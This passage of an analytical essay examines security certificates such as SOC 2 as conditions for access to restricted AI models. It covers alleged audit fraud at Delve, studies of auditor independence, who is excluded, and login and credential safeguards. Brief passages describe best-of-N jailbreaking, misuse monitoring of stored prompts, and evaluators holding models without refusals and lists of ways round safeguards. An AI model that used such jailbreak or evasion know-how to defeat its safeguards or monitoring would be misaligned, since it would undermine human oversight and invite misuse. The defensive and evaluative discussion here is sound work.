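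Shared sentences prove little by themselves. Small software companies often rent servers from the same few cloud providers, so they may well have similar controls, and a template for describing them saves money. Identical test results are much harder to explain, because in a Type II audit the auditor is supposed to design the tests and record the results. DeepDelver reports that all 259 Type II drafts contained the same tests and results, including a sentence with the same missing word. Every draft stated that the company had had no security incidents, no significant changes in key roles and no departing customers during the audit period.

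Even if each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that all 259 would do so would be about 1 in 590,000. Some drafts also contained the auditor's conclusion before the client had supplied a description of its system.

DeepDelver says the final reports on Delve customers' websites had the same text as the drafts, with only a signature added. The writer shows this for two companies and says it holds for the rest. If so, an auditor signed the text without changing it, and the results can't be innocently explained as placeholders that an auditor would later check and replace. DeepDelver says Delve had told one client that drafts were only a starting point.

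DeepDelver's further allegations rest more on the writer's own experience. DeepDelver says that Delve gave clients minutes of board meetings that had never taken place, which they could accept with a click, and a standard list of ten risks in place of a real risk assessment. According to the writer, some colleagues had not completed their security tasks when the audit period began, so Delve marked their training, background checks and laptop security as complete and invented the evidence. DeepDelver also alleges that most of the audits went to Indian firms that had little more than a postal address in the United States and signed whatever Delve sent them.

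The writer's account of buying the service shows how the incentives might work. Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2. When the writer's company seemed ready to choose a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. The writer says the test never took place. Quite a few large customers accepted the report without looking at it. Others asked to see the penetration test and the latest risk assessment, and the writer's company could not answer honestly and lost several deals. If this account is accurate, a customer could expose the problem with one follow-up question.

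After the leak, Kaushik told clients in an email that the claims were false and assured them that they were compliant and their audit reports were valid. Delve also published an article claiming that no two of its audit reports were the same. According to DeepDelver, the company blames jealous competitors for the accusations. DeepDelver is anonymous, so a competitor could be involved, but a competitor's motive would not explain the identical test results if the files are genuine. Kaushik confirmed in his email that draft reports leaked, but not that every file DeepDelver published is authentic.

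MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), reported in April that the startup accelerator Y Combinator, an early backer of Delve, no longer lists the company in its directory. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* quotes Delve's chief operating officer as saying the two had "parted ways", and adds that the investor Insight Partners had also distanced itself. Simplify's *Delve Technologies* notes that LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to AI models, left Delve for a competitor after a malware incident. These departures do not establish fraud, because investors and customers may leave to protect their reputations whether or not the accusations are true.

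The latest official statement is a notice that was on the AICPA's ethics page in June 2026. The institute is "looking into" anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It promises to act against its members if the auditors involved broke professional standards, avoided peer review or had no licence. The notice contains no finding, and there is no known finding by a court or the police. An AI company that receives a report prepared through Delve therefore has good reason to ask for fresh evidence, but should not assume that the applicant lied.

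### What happened when auditors stopped depending on their clients

One scandal, even a proven one, could be the work of a few dishonest people. A better test of the payment arrangement is to change how auditors are chosen and paid and see whether their reports change. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran such an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

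Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had hired private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. An audit team could take on at most 15 factories a year, an audit firm could not serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

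The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

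Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because these looked more believable than very low ones. The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

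The factories also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories had the most to fear from an honest report.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still skip the measurements. A reputation for leniency would still attract clients if auditors were not assigned at random.

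A SOC 2 audit also involves more judgement than a pollution reading. Two honest auditors might disagree about whether a control suits a company's risks, but they should agree on whether a former employee's account was still open on a given date. An outsider could recheck the account's status, as the engineers rechecked a chimney's pollution reading.

AI companies could not easily copy the whole system, because they do not license accountants and none of them buys enough audits to set the fees. Even Gujarat's regulator, which had legal powers, approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in 2012 but did not introduce them until January 2015, according to the research funder 3ie (2019).

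### When a seal attracts the wrong applicants

A lenient certifier can attract bad applicants, which is worse than just missing them. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) studied the privacy seals that websites display to reassure visitors. The best-known certifier, TRUSTe, relied mainly on what websites stated about themselves, while a competitor, BBBOnLine, evaluated applicants in more detail.

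To measure trustworthiness independently of the certifiers, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites automatically. The software gave each website a fresh email address, then counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs each site offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman applied the results to about half a million popular websites.

| Seal | Websites with the seal | Untrustworthy websites with the seal | Untrustworthy share of websites without it |
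|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

Websites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. The gap remained statistically significant when Edelman controlled for site popularity, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. BBBOnLine's better result is based on only three untrustworthy websites and could be due to chance.

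A likely reason is that the seal was worth most to websites with something to hide. A site that plans to send its visitors junk mail gains a lot from looking safe, while a famous shop gains little. TRUSTe also had little reason to turn such sites away, because certifiers earn a fee for each seal they issue but nothing for a rejection, as Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*.

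The problem appears to have grown over time. None of the 28 websites with the TRUSTe seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 with the seal in January 2006. This count includes less popular websites, so the figure is lower than the one in the table. Edelman suggests that visitors were slow to adjust their opinion of the seal, so later, less trustworthy members benefited from the good reputation of the first ones.

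The study has weaknesses. Edelman sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, whose ratings he used to judge websites. TRUSTe's rules did not cover junk mail or spyware in the way those ratings did, so a website could keep every promise it made to TRUSTe and still fail Edelman's test. TRUSTe (2006) rejected his conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and all the others had to make changes first. Even if that is true, seal holders could still be worse than average if enough bad websites applied.

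Later events support the suspicion that TRUSTe's checks were weak. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company skipped more than 1,000 promised annual rechecks between 2006 and 2013, and approved a final settlement (FTC, 2015). BBBOnLine, the stricter certifier, had issued only 631 privacy seals and had a backlog of applicants. It later stopped accepting new applicants, apparently because so few websites had joined.

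A SOC 2 report takes far more work than a TRUSTe seal did, and the insurance figures for Cyber Essentials show that organisations with a security certificate can be much better risks than those without one. Companies with a SOC 2 report are therefore unlikely to be worse risks now than companies without one, but this could gradually change if reports became easy to buy.

### How much does an easy certificate tell you?

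Edelman uses probability theory to show that a certificate is evidence of its holder's trustworthiness only if trustworthy applicants hold it more often than untrustworthy ones do. The strength of that evidence depends on the size of the difference.

Suppose 1,000 companies apply for access to a restricted model, and 900 are well run and 100 are badly run (these figures are invented). The AI company requires a certificate, which 80% of the well-run applicants and 20% of the badly run ones hold. Then certificates become easy to buy, and the share of badly run applicants that hold one rises to 70%.

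| | Hard to get | Easy to get |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run applicants with a certificate | 720 of 900 | 720 of 900 |
| Badly run applicants with a certificate | 20 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Share of certificate holders who are well run | 97.3% | 91.1% |
| Well-run applicants rejected | 180 | 180 |

When certificates are hard to get, requiring one raises the share of well-run companies from 90% among applicants to 97.3% among those admitted. When they are easy to get, the share rises to only 91.1%. The requirement rejects a fifth of the well-run applicants in both cases, so easy certificates remove most of its benefit without reducing the harm to those companies. With easy certificates, it turns away 210 companies, of which 180 are well run.

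Before anyone looks at a certificate, the odds that an applicant is well run are 9 to 1. If the certificate is hard to get, 80% of well-run applicants have it and 20% of the others do, so having it multiplies the odds by four, to 36 to 1. If it is easy to get, 80% of well-run applicants have it and 70% of the others do, so having it multiplies the odds by only 1.14, to about 10 to 1.

The AI company might not notice the change. It would admit 790 companies instead of 740, and all would have submitted the right kind of document. To find out that 70 were badly run, it would have to recheck some companies' controls or wait for something to go wrong.

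Well-run companies would probably buy easy certificates too. If 95% of them and 90% of the others held one, the requirement would reject only 45 well-run applicants, but 90.5% of certificate holders would be well run, compared with 90% of all applicants. The requirement would then do less harm, but it would barely help to identify well-run companies. If badly run companies held certificates more often than well-run ones, as untrustworthy websites did with the TRUSTe seal, a certificate would be evidence against the applicant.

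### Admission becomes a credential too

Companies now advertise their admission to an AI company's access programme as a sign that they can be trusted. A security firm might tell a hospital that Anthropic has vetted it and given it access to models that few others can use. The claim may be true and may reasonably impress the hospital, but if the firm proved its security programme to Anthropic with a SOC 2 report, the hospital is partly relying on that report, perhaps without knowing it.

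The hospital may count the same evidence twice. In the example with hard certificates, suppose that admission depends only on the certificate. If the hospital treats the certificate and the admission as separate tests, it will multiply the odds by four twice and reach 144 to 1. It will then expect one badly run company in 145, when the true figure is one in 37.

Real programmes check more than a certificate, so the hospital does learn something new from the firm's admission. Anthropic asks Red Team applicants for evidence of the team's skill, and OpenAI verifies that a business exists. Neither check shows that the firm will look after the hospital's records. An AI company could reduce the confusion by publishing what it verifies for each tier and forbidding customers from presenting admission as a security endorsement.

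In hindsight, DeepDelver sees many warning signs in Delve's sale to the writer's company. At the time, the company wanted to finish the job quickly and assumed that Delve must be sound if well-known companies used it. Those companies may have reasoned the same way about one another.

### What could keep the certificate honest?

Defenders of SOC 2 can point out that accountants review one another's work. In May 2026 the AICPA warned peer reviewers that checking one SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal that a firm issues template reports. According to the Journal of Accountancy, a reviewer who sees warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, may now pick about five audits led by different partners and compare them. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably conclude that the audits did not meet professional standards. The firm may then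 have to change how it works or let an outsider review its completed audits. This comparison would probably expose the pattern DeepDelver describes.

However, a new CPA firm can sell reports before anyone has peer-reviewed its work, according to Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*, which comes from a company that sells security products. The AICPA can discipline only its own members and has to refer unlicensed firms to state boards of accountancy. Dozens of buyers may have received a report before a board acts.

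An AI company can vet applicants' auditors itself. Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) explains that anyone can look up an audit firm's peer review status in an AICPA database, and suggests asking for the firm's latest peer review report. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) recommends checking whether the auditor designed its own tests and whether it has a business relationship with the compliance software vendor. The AI company could investigate each auditor once and reuse the findings for every applicant that hired it.

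ISO 27001 has a stronger safeguard here, because checking for accreditation should catch a certificate from a firm that nobody supervises. But even accredited certifiers depend on fees from the companies they certify, as do certifiers under the newer AI standards, so they have a reason to be lenient. Accreditation makes leniency riskier for them, but an accreditor cannot watch every audit.

Reading the whole report is a more direct remedy. In *The Delve Scandal*, a commentary from the law firm Jackson Lewis, Lazzarotti warns companies against treating a supplier's SOC 2 report as a box to check. A careful reader can see whether the controls fit the business and whether the auditor found any exceptions. For some items, Anthropic accepts a page on the applicant's own website. This is a weakness if DeepDelver is right that Delve let clients publish a page of security claims before doing any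 of the work.

An AI company with hundreds of applicants can also spot template reports more easily than an ordinary buyer. A buyer who reads a single template report may find it convincing, because the repetition shows only when several are compared. The AI company could search all the reports it receives for identical test results, much as DeepDelver did. Vendors could respond by using a language model to reword each report. The reviewer would then have to ask for underlying evidence, such as the penetration test that some of the writer's customers wanted to see.

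A contract can also penalize dishonesty, as OpenAI's terms for Daybreak do for false answers on the intake form. This gives managers a reason to check their answers before they sign. Penalties work less well on a company whose own vendor has deceived it, or one that expects nobody to check. The Delve allegations include an admission that the writer's own company adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate, passed the resulting claims on to customers, and kept quiet.

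Suppose access to a model is worth $200,000 to a careless company, and a false statement would cost it $2 million if the AI company found out. With a 5% chance of discovery, the expected cost of lying is $100,000, so the company still gains by lying. With a 20% chance, the share of readings that the engineers in Gujarat rechecked, the expected cost rises to $400,000, which is more than the access is worth.

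## Who is kept out by a certificate requirement?

A certificate requirement turns away some well-run applicants along with the badly run ones. Many of the well-run ones would be small, new or poor organisations that cannot pay for an audit or wait for one to finish. Today's access programmes exclude few applicants this way, because only Anthropic's Red Team rules for a company's own staff mention a certificate, and those rules also accept other proof. But the exclusion of well-run applicants would matter a great deal if AI companies began to require certificates.

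### What a first certificate costs

A company can't hurry a SOC 2 Type II report much. The audit period was three months in OneMeta's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2025) and twelve in QuesTek's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 2)* (2026). The auditor then needs time to finish the work. Automation Consultants' *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025) is dated 10 December 2025, ten weeks after its audit period ended on 1 October. A small firm that prepares for two months, chooses a three-month period and waits ten weeks for its report would need about seven months, or about ten with a six-month period.

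ISO/IEC 27001 certification requires no fixed observation period, but the firm must assess its risks, run its management system long enough to produce records, and audit itself before the certifier's main visit. Half a year is a reasonable guess for a firm starting with little in place.

New models can come out faster than a firm can get a SOC 2 report. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had reached Mythos 5.2 by November. A firm that began work on a report in April would have received it about three versions later.

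Published prices vary widely, and most come from companies that sell audits or audit software. The budget below is for a ten-person security firm and uses assumed round figures, not market averages.

| First-year cost | SOC 2 Type II | ISO/IEC 27001 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor or certifier | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| Compliance software | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Consultant to carry out the internal audit | – | $5,000 |
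| Staff time (300 hours at $75) | $22,500 | $22,500 |
| Total | $50,500 | $47,500 |

Staff time is the largest cost and the hardest to predict. The SOC 2 total would fall to $39,250 if the firm needed only 150 hours and rise to $73,000 if it needed 600.

If the firm has revenue of $1.5 million and a 10% profit margin, the SOC 2 report would cost about a third of its annual profit, or $5,050 per employee. A company with 1,000 staff could pay five times as much and spend only about $250 per employee. The expense also recurs. According to an AICPA notice in Automation Consultants' report, a company may display the SOC logo for only twelve months after the date of its SOC report.

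By comparison, two $50 hardware keys for each of the ten employees would cost $1,000 and do more than the audit to stop a thief with a stolen password.

### Small security firms

A firm that tests other companies' systems can avoid the cost of certification. Anthropic asks such firms for evidence of professional standing instead of a certificate, and OpenAI's published Daybreak rules don't mention a certificate.

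A small firm is more likely to fail on age or headcount. Without an accreditation, a credit for finding a flaw or similar proof, it needs a business registration at least a year old and two certified testers. A specialist who left a large consultancy less than a year ago to work alone would fail both requirements, however skilled they are. They could still apply for Defense Access. Under Anthropic's rules, an organisation that applies for a higher tier also receives any lower tier it qualifies for while the review continues. But neither option allows work reserved for the Red Team tier, such as developing exploits.

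The certificate matters most to a small private software company whose red team has no other accepted proof. Its cheapest option may be to hire a testing firm that Anthropic has already approved. The company would still benefit from the model, but its own testers, who know its systems best, would not use it.

### Volunteers, universities and public bodies

Open-source maintainers look after software that anyone may use and change, often without pay. They can apply to Anthropic as individuals for Defense Access, which covers checking whether a reported flaw is real. That is probably what most of them need.

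Many projects are not legal entities. A group of volunteers in six countries has no registration number, so each volunteer must apply separately for access that Anthropic limits to that person. Maintainers who work under a pseudonym have to show a government photo ID. Individuals on the Pro plan, the cheapest that qualifies, must also buy usage credits to use Mythos.

Universities can apply as organisations, but Anthropic's Red Team rules have no category for academic research. A professor who studies how exploits work would probably have to present the laboratory as an in-house red team and prove that the university has a security programme. Most universities do not publish annual reports like those of listed companies, so an ISO 27001 certificate could become important. The Red Team tier also requires background checks and organisation-controlled devices, which would be awkward for a laboratory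 whose students use their own laptops. OpenAI's biology programmes suit universities better because the company asks about misconduct policies and oversight, which a university is likely to have already.

**A town's water utility** does not need a certificate for Defense Access, but it is short of people as well as money. A town with one IT employee may have nobody to fill in the application, hand out hardware keys and read Claude's findings. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that defenders of critical infrastructure face severe shortages of resources. In October it launched the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which offers them on-site engineers and threat research as well as models. For a small utility, the engineers may be the most valuable part.

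### Countries with few accredited certifiers

A company in a country without an accredited certifier can hire one from abroad, because accreditors recognise one another's work. It may have to pay for the auditors' travel and translate its policies. A US accounting firm can do much of a SOC 2 audit remotely, but it charges in dollars, and a fee that a company in Boston can manage could exceed a security engineer's annual salary in Dakar.

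Anthropic's other proofs help some of these companies. A researcher anywhere can be credited in the CVE catalogue for finding a software flaw, and the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams has members around the world. But several proofs fit American and British applicants best. Anthropic's examples of testing accreditations include Britain's CHECK and America's FedRAMP, and the annual-report proof mainly suits companies listed in the United States.

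An organisation's nationality can matter more than its certificates. When the US government suspended Mythos 5 under export controls, Anthropic restored access to a set of US organisations. A bank in Lagos would still have had no access, even with an ISO 27001 certificate.

### Outside evaluators need more access than customers

Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities, often before release. They may need to see or change how a model works, while a customer needs only its answers. If a security requirement excludes an evaluator, the public loses an independent check on the developer.

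Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access:

- With black-box access, evaluators can send requests and read the answers.
- Grey-box access adds limited information from inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word.
- With white-box access, evaluators can examine all of the model's internal workings and retrain it.

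Evaluators often get only black-box access, and only for days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such short tests can miss a dangerous ability. For example, a model may refuse a request it could have carried out, so Charnock and colleagues see value in letting evaluators test versions that don't refuse requests. Deeper access and more time would also let evaluators repeat tests and try other methods.

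An evaluator might hold a model without refusals, details of how its safeguards work and a list of ways around them, all of which a thief would value too. Charnock and colleagues judge that developers can probably manage this risk with measures that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what the work requires, staff screening and on-site rooms for reading documents. Developers can also let evaluators run deeper tests through an API without handing over the weights.

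The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, reached a similar view after workshops with AI companies, evaluators and security specialists. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate the risks of each kind of access and consider the power to modify a model's internals the most dangerous. Stolen credentials, and accounts that stay open after the work ends, make every kind of access riskier.

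The study proposes that, in return for access, evaluators use hardware keys, train their staff, report breaches and accept end dates on their accounts. It also proposes a mandatory assessment of an evaluator's "security posture" before it gets access. The study does not name SOC 2 or ISO 27001 as a requirement or define what the assessment should contain. A developer in a hurry might well accept a SOC 2 report as that assessment, which would suit an established evaluator but shut out a new one with three researchers unless someone paid for the audit.

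Hurel and colleagues found that decisions about evaluators' access "remain ad hoc" and that security expectations are inconsistent. They recommend shared standards, which could save evaluators from having to meet each developer's requirements separately. Google supported the study, and developers have an interest in strict security for outsiders, but Hurel and colleagues also warn that too little access makes evaluations less useful.

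METR does not appear to have said publicly why it sought a SOC 2 report. The most likely reason is that it holds sensitive information about unreleased models. A developer may have asked for the audit, or METR may have sought it before anyone asked.

Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent evaluators appropriate access. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not define "appropriate", but a signatory would at least have to explain a policy of keeping evaluators out. Small companies that want access as customers have no similar commitment to rely on.

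### A regulator without an appeal

An AI company that sets the rules for access to a powerful model has some of the influence of a licensing authority. If the best tools for finding software flaws come from two or three companies, their rules affect who can compete as a security tester, even though the law lets anyone do the work with the client's permission. In a democracy, a public licensing authority usually has to follow published law and give reasons, and a court can overrule it, but a company's reviewers face few such limits.

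Anthropic's published rules describe no appeal to anyone outside the company. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, which Anthropic recommends if something has changed or the evidence is stronger. After approval, Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A firm that had built its business on Claude could therefore lose access over a misread request, with no independent review. OpenAI's customers face a similar risk. When its identity checks turned out to be faulty, OpenAI removed access from the affected accounts, and their owners had to apply again.

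The comparison with a regulator has limits. Anthropic can refuse its own help, but it cannot forbid anyone to test software. Someone without special access can still use its ordinary models to review code and fix known problems, although Anthropic says those models' safeguards block most cybersecurity work. A refused applicant can also try OpenAI, Google or a model that anyone can download. A company that expects to be blamed for misuse also has a fair claim to choose its customers.

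Those answers are convincing while the companies' rules differ. If every company required a SOC 2 report, an organisation that could not afford one would have no comparable alternative. The answers also become less convincing as governments get involved. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access, so a refused applicant may not know which of them objected, which would affect what it could challenge in court.

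A published list of accepted evidence is still fairer than choosing customers by invitation. Anthropic picked the first members of Project Glasswing itself, and a capable firm that nobody there had heard of could do little to get in. With a list, the same firm can see what it lacks and obtain it. A certificate is expensive, but a firm can buy one without knowing anyone at an AI company. A list also makes unfair treatment easier to spot, because two firms with the same evidence can compare their results.

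Anthropic can still refuse a firm that matches a category on its list, since it warns that a match does not guarantee approval. A front company can also use the list to learn what to prepare. Even so, a firm that is refused after meeting every published condition has a specific complaint to make, unlike a firm that was never invited.

### Who audits the decision to restrict a model?

Customers have to prove things about themselves to use a restricted model but cannot check the developer's reasons for restricting it. State of AI's *Your AI Vendor Is Issuing Its Own SOC 2* (2026), an opinion piece on a marketing company's website, makes this complaint about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI rated the model a critical cybersecurity risk after writing the rating framework, setting the threshold and running the tests itself, and no independent auditor has publicly confirmed the result.

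In a SOC 2 audit, by contrast, outsiders write and apply the criteria. State of AI urges customers to ask AI companies for an outside assessment of such ratings, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and for advance notice when a company rewrites its framework.

The complaint is fair, but the article overstates the independence of SOC 2 auditors when it describes the auditor as having no stake in the result, because the audited company pays the auditor. State of AI also concedes that experts have not agreed on how to measure dangerous abilities, and that each extra person who sees a working attack could leak it. OpenAI did face some outside scrutiny, since the US government reviewed Astra's cybersecurity risks before release.

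Outside evaluators could check a developer's rating of how dangerous a model is, provided the developer gave them enough access and time. This would matter to the people whom the restrictions exclude, because when a developer overrates the danger, small firms needlessly pay for audits or do without the model. Evaluators could also catch ratings that are too low, which expose the public to risks that nobody has vetted.

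### Findings without the model

An AI company can reduce exclusion by giving people a model's results without letting them use the model. In August 2026 Anthropic began doing this with Claude Security, a service that searches a customer's code for flaws. The customer selects a repository, and Claude Mythos 5 scans it. For each flaw, the customer receives a category, ratings for severity and confidence, and a suggested fix, which a person must approve before anyone applies it. The customer cannot tell Mythos to write an exploit.

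The customer's own security then matters less, because someone who stole a login would get a scanner rather than an unrestricted model. Some danger remains, because a list of unrepaired flaws is useful to an attacker. A dishonest customer might also submit someone else's code, although the service is meant for code the customer owns.

Claude Security is also narrower than direct access. It does not investigate break-ins or test live networks. At launch it was open only to customers on Enterprise plans, so it did little for the smallest organisations. Anthropic is working with security companies to put Mythos into products that hospitals and utilities already use, which could reach more of them.

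In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects. Maintainers who join receive reports by email, with steps to reproduce each suspected flaw and sometimes a fix. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains why the company offers to send reports that no person has checked. Its models had found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months, but its staff had reviewed only about 6,000.

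*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that penetration testers checked 97 serious findings from early scans of 48 projects. They found 96 to be genuine, although 11 of those duplicated known issues or other findings. Anthropic warns that scan reports can still exaggerate a flaw's severity or be wrong about what a project is meant to protect against.

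Maintainers do not need a certificate to join OSS Scanner, but its other criteria exclude some projects. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page limits the service to established projects that matter to infrastructure and users' security, and brand-new projects do not usually qualify. The service is for teams that already keep up with reports of serious flaws. A widely used library maintained by one exhausted volunteer might therefore be a poor fit, even though it may need help the most.

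Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund could help fill that gap. It offers $35 million to organisations that patch flaws in open-source software, automate scanning and patching, or try designs that prevent whole classes of attack. Anthropic planned to start with a small number of large pilot grants, so a lone maintainer would probably benefit only through a bigger organisation. The funding also comes as credits for using Claude, which can pay for a scan and a draft patch, but the volunteer still has to check them unpaid.

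## What could an AI company check instead of, or as well as, a certificate?

An AI company has four ways to find out whether a customer protects its access to a restricted model. The customer can declare it, an auditor can report it, the AI company's platform can enforce it, or the AI company can observe how the customer uses the model. Suppose a tester leaves a bank for another job, and the AI company wants to be sure the tester can no longer use the bank's account.

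- **Declared:** The bank states on its application that it closes departing employees' accounts within a day. A declaration is cheap and can cover any subject, but the AI company learns only what the bank believes or chooses to write.
- **Audited:** An accountant compares a sample of departure dates with the dates on which the bank closed the accounts. This evidence is independent, but it describes last year and may not include this tester.
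- **Enforced:** The platform accepts a login only if the bank's own sign-in system has confirmed the person within the past few hours. Once the bank closes the tester's main account, access to the model soon ends too, even if nobody at the bank remembered the model.
- **Observed:** The AI company notices that an account which used to send requests from Frankfurt in office hours now sends them at night from another country. It can catch a failure that the other checks missed, but only after the tester has used the model again.

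OpenAI cannot easily see whether a bank's employee used a hardware key, because the employee signs in to the bank's system first. But OpenID Connect, a common standard for passing on logins, has an optional field in which the bank's system can record how the person signed in. An AI company could refuse any login whose record does not mention a hardware key. The bank could still set up its system to fill in the field falsely, but someone would have to do that on purpose, whereas a person filling in a form might tick a box without checking that the answer is true.

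### How a hardware key defeats a fake login page

An attacker could send the tester a link to a perfect copy of Claude's login page. If the tester enters a password and a code from a text message, the attacker's page can pass both to the real site within seconds. The code shows that the tester has the right phone, but it isn't tied to the page where the tester typed it.

A hardware key makes that connection. When the tester registers it with a website, the device creates two linked numbers for that site alone, a private key and a public key. The private key never leaves the device, and the website keeps the public key. At each login, the site sends a new random number. The browser adds the address of the page it is actually showing, and the device signs the result with the private key. The site checks the signature with the public key.

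Even if the tester doesn't notice that the page is fake, the browser supplies the fake address. The device has no private key for that address, so the attacker gets no signature that the real site would accept. A signature from an earlier login wouldn't work either, because it contains an old random number.

The protection covers only signing in. Malicious software on the tester's laptop could copy the session cookie, the small piece of data that keeps the tester logged in, and an attacker could use it until it expired. The AI company therefore has good reason to ask for managed devices as well.

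Attackers can also get around the key by posing as a user who has lost it. Advanced Account Security, the setting that OpenAI requires of individual Daybreak users, therefore turns off passwords, emailed and texted codes, and ordinary recovery by email. It also signs the user out of every device at enrolment, which would remove an intruder already in the account. OpenAI warns that people who lose all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may never get their accounts back.

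### Short-lived credentials and network allowlists

When a program sends requests overnight, nobody is there to press the button on a hardware key. Programs have traditionally used a stored API key instead, which anyone with a copy can use.

With Workload Identity Federation, which Anthropic recommends, the program stores no Anthropic key. Instead, the bank's cloud provider gives the program a short-lived, signed statement of the program's identity. The program sends this statement to Anthropic, which checks the provider's signature and confirms that the bank has authorised the program. Anthropic then returns a temporary credential.

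If someone steals a seven-day key at a random moment, it has three and a half days left on average, compared with 30 minutes for a credential that lasts an hour. But a thief who controls the program while it is running can keep requesting new credentials, so the bank still has to protect its servers.

A network allowlist, which OpenAI requires by default for API use of GPT-6 Cyber, makes a stolen key useless outside the bank's network. An attacker who forged the bank's address still couldn't open a connection, because OpenAI's replies would go to the bank. But an allowlist doesn't prevent misuse by an employee inside the bank, and it gives weak protection if dozens of contractors share the approved network.

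### Which defences hold up against AI-assisted attackers?

In April 2026, a few days after announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic published advice on this question in *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense*. The advice distinguishes defences that make an attack tedious from those that block it. The first kind includes rate limits, unusual network ports, extra machines that an attacker has to pass through, and sign-in codes sent by text message. Anthropic considers these much less effective now, because an AI model can easily work through tedious steps. It prefers defences that would stop even an attacker with unlimited patience: credentials tied to hardware, tokens that expire, and networks with no route to the target.

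Anthropic tells organisations with SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 programmes that its recommendations "will map directly onto controls you are already tracking". Both standards cover the same subjects, including sign-in, credentials and software updates, but an organisation can meet them with less strict controls than Anthropic recommends. For example, an auditor can accept codes sent by text message, which Anthropic lists among the defences that are losing their value. METR's audited deadline for critical security patches is three days, while Anthropic recommends updating internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available.

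Audits may encourage delays in patching. An auditor wants evidence that somebody approved each change to a system, and a cautious company may respond with a long approval process. Anthropic warns that a two-week approval cycle for patches is itself a security risk. A company can avoid this conflict by deciding in advance who may approve emergency patches and recording each approval.

Anthropic sells AI models, so its suggestions to use them for code review and incident response deserve some scepticism. Its advice on hardware keys and short-lived tokens is easier to trust, because security specialists recommended both long before Mythos.

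The advice also covers organisations without a security team, which should turn on automatic updates, let specialist providers run services such as databases and email, use passkeys or hardware keys wherever possible, and enable the free security tools on their code host. An AI company could ask a two-person testing firm about these four measures, which would cost the firm far less than an audit.

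SOC 2 reports may become more informative about these matters. EY expects future reports to explain how companies find, rank and repair flaws (*AI vulnerability discovery is reshaping SOC reporting*). The AICPA has also proposed an update to the criteria, with comments due by 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). AI companies could ask for phishing-resistant sign-in in their comments, though the AICPA would probably add it as an optional point of focus at most.

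### Monitoring after admission

An AI company that examines each request separately will miss some attacks. Listing the computers on a network, writing a login script and compressing a folder of files are all ordinary tasks for a security tester. But together, requests for these tasks may be part of an attempt to break in and steal data if the target company never hired the tester. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work.

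Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models for 30 days. Automated systems search them for patterns of misuse. Staff cannot normally read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can read one after a system flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each viewing. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

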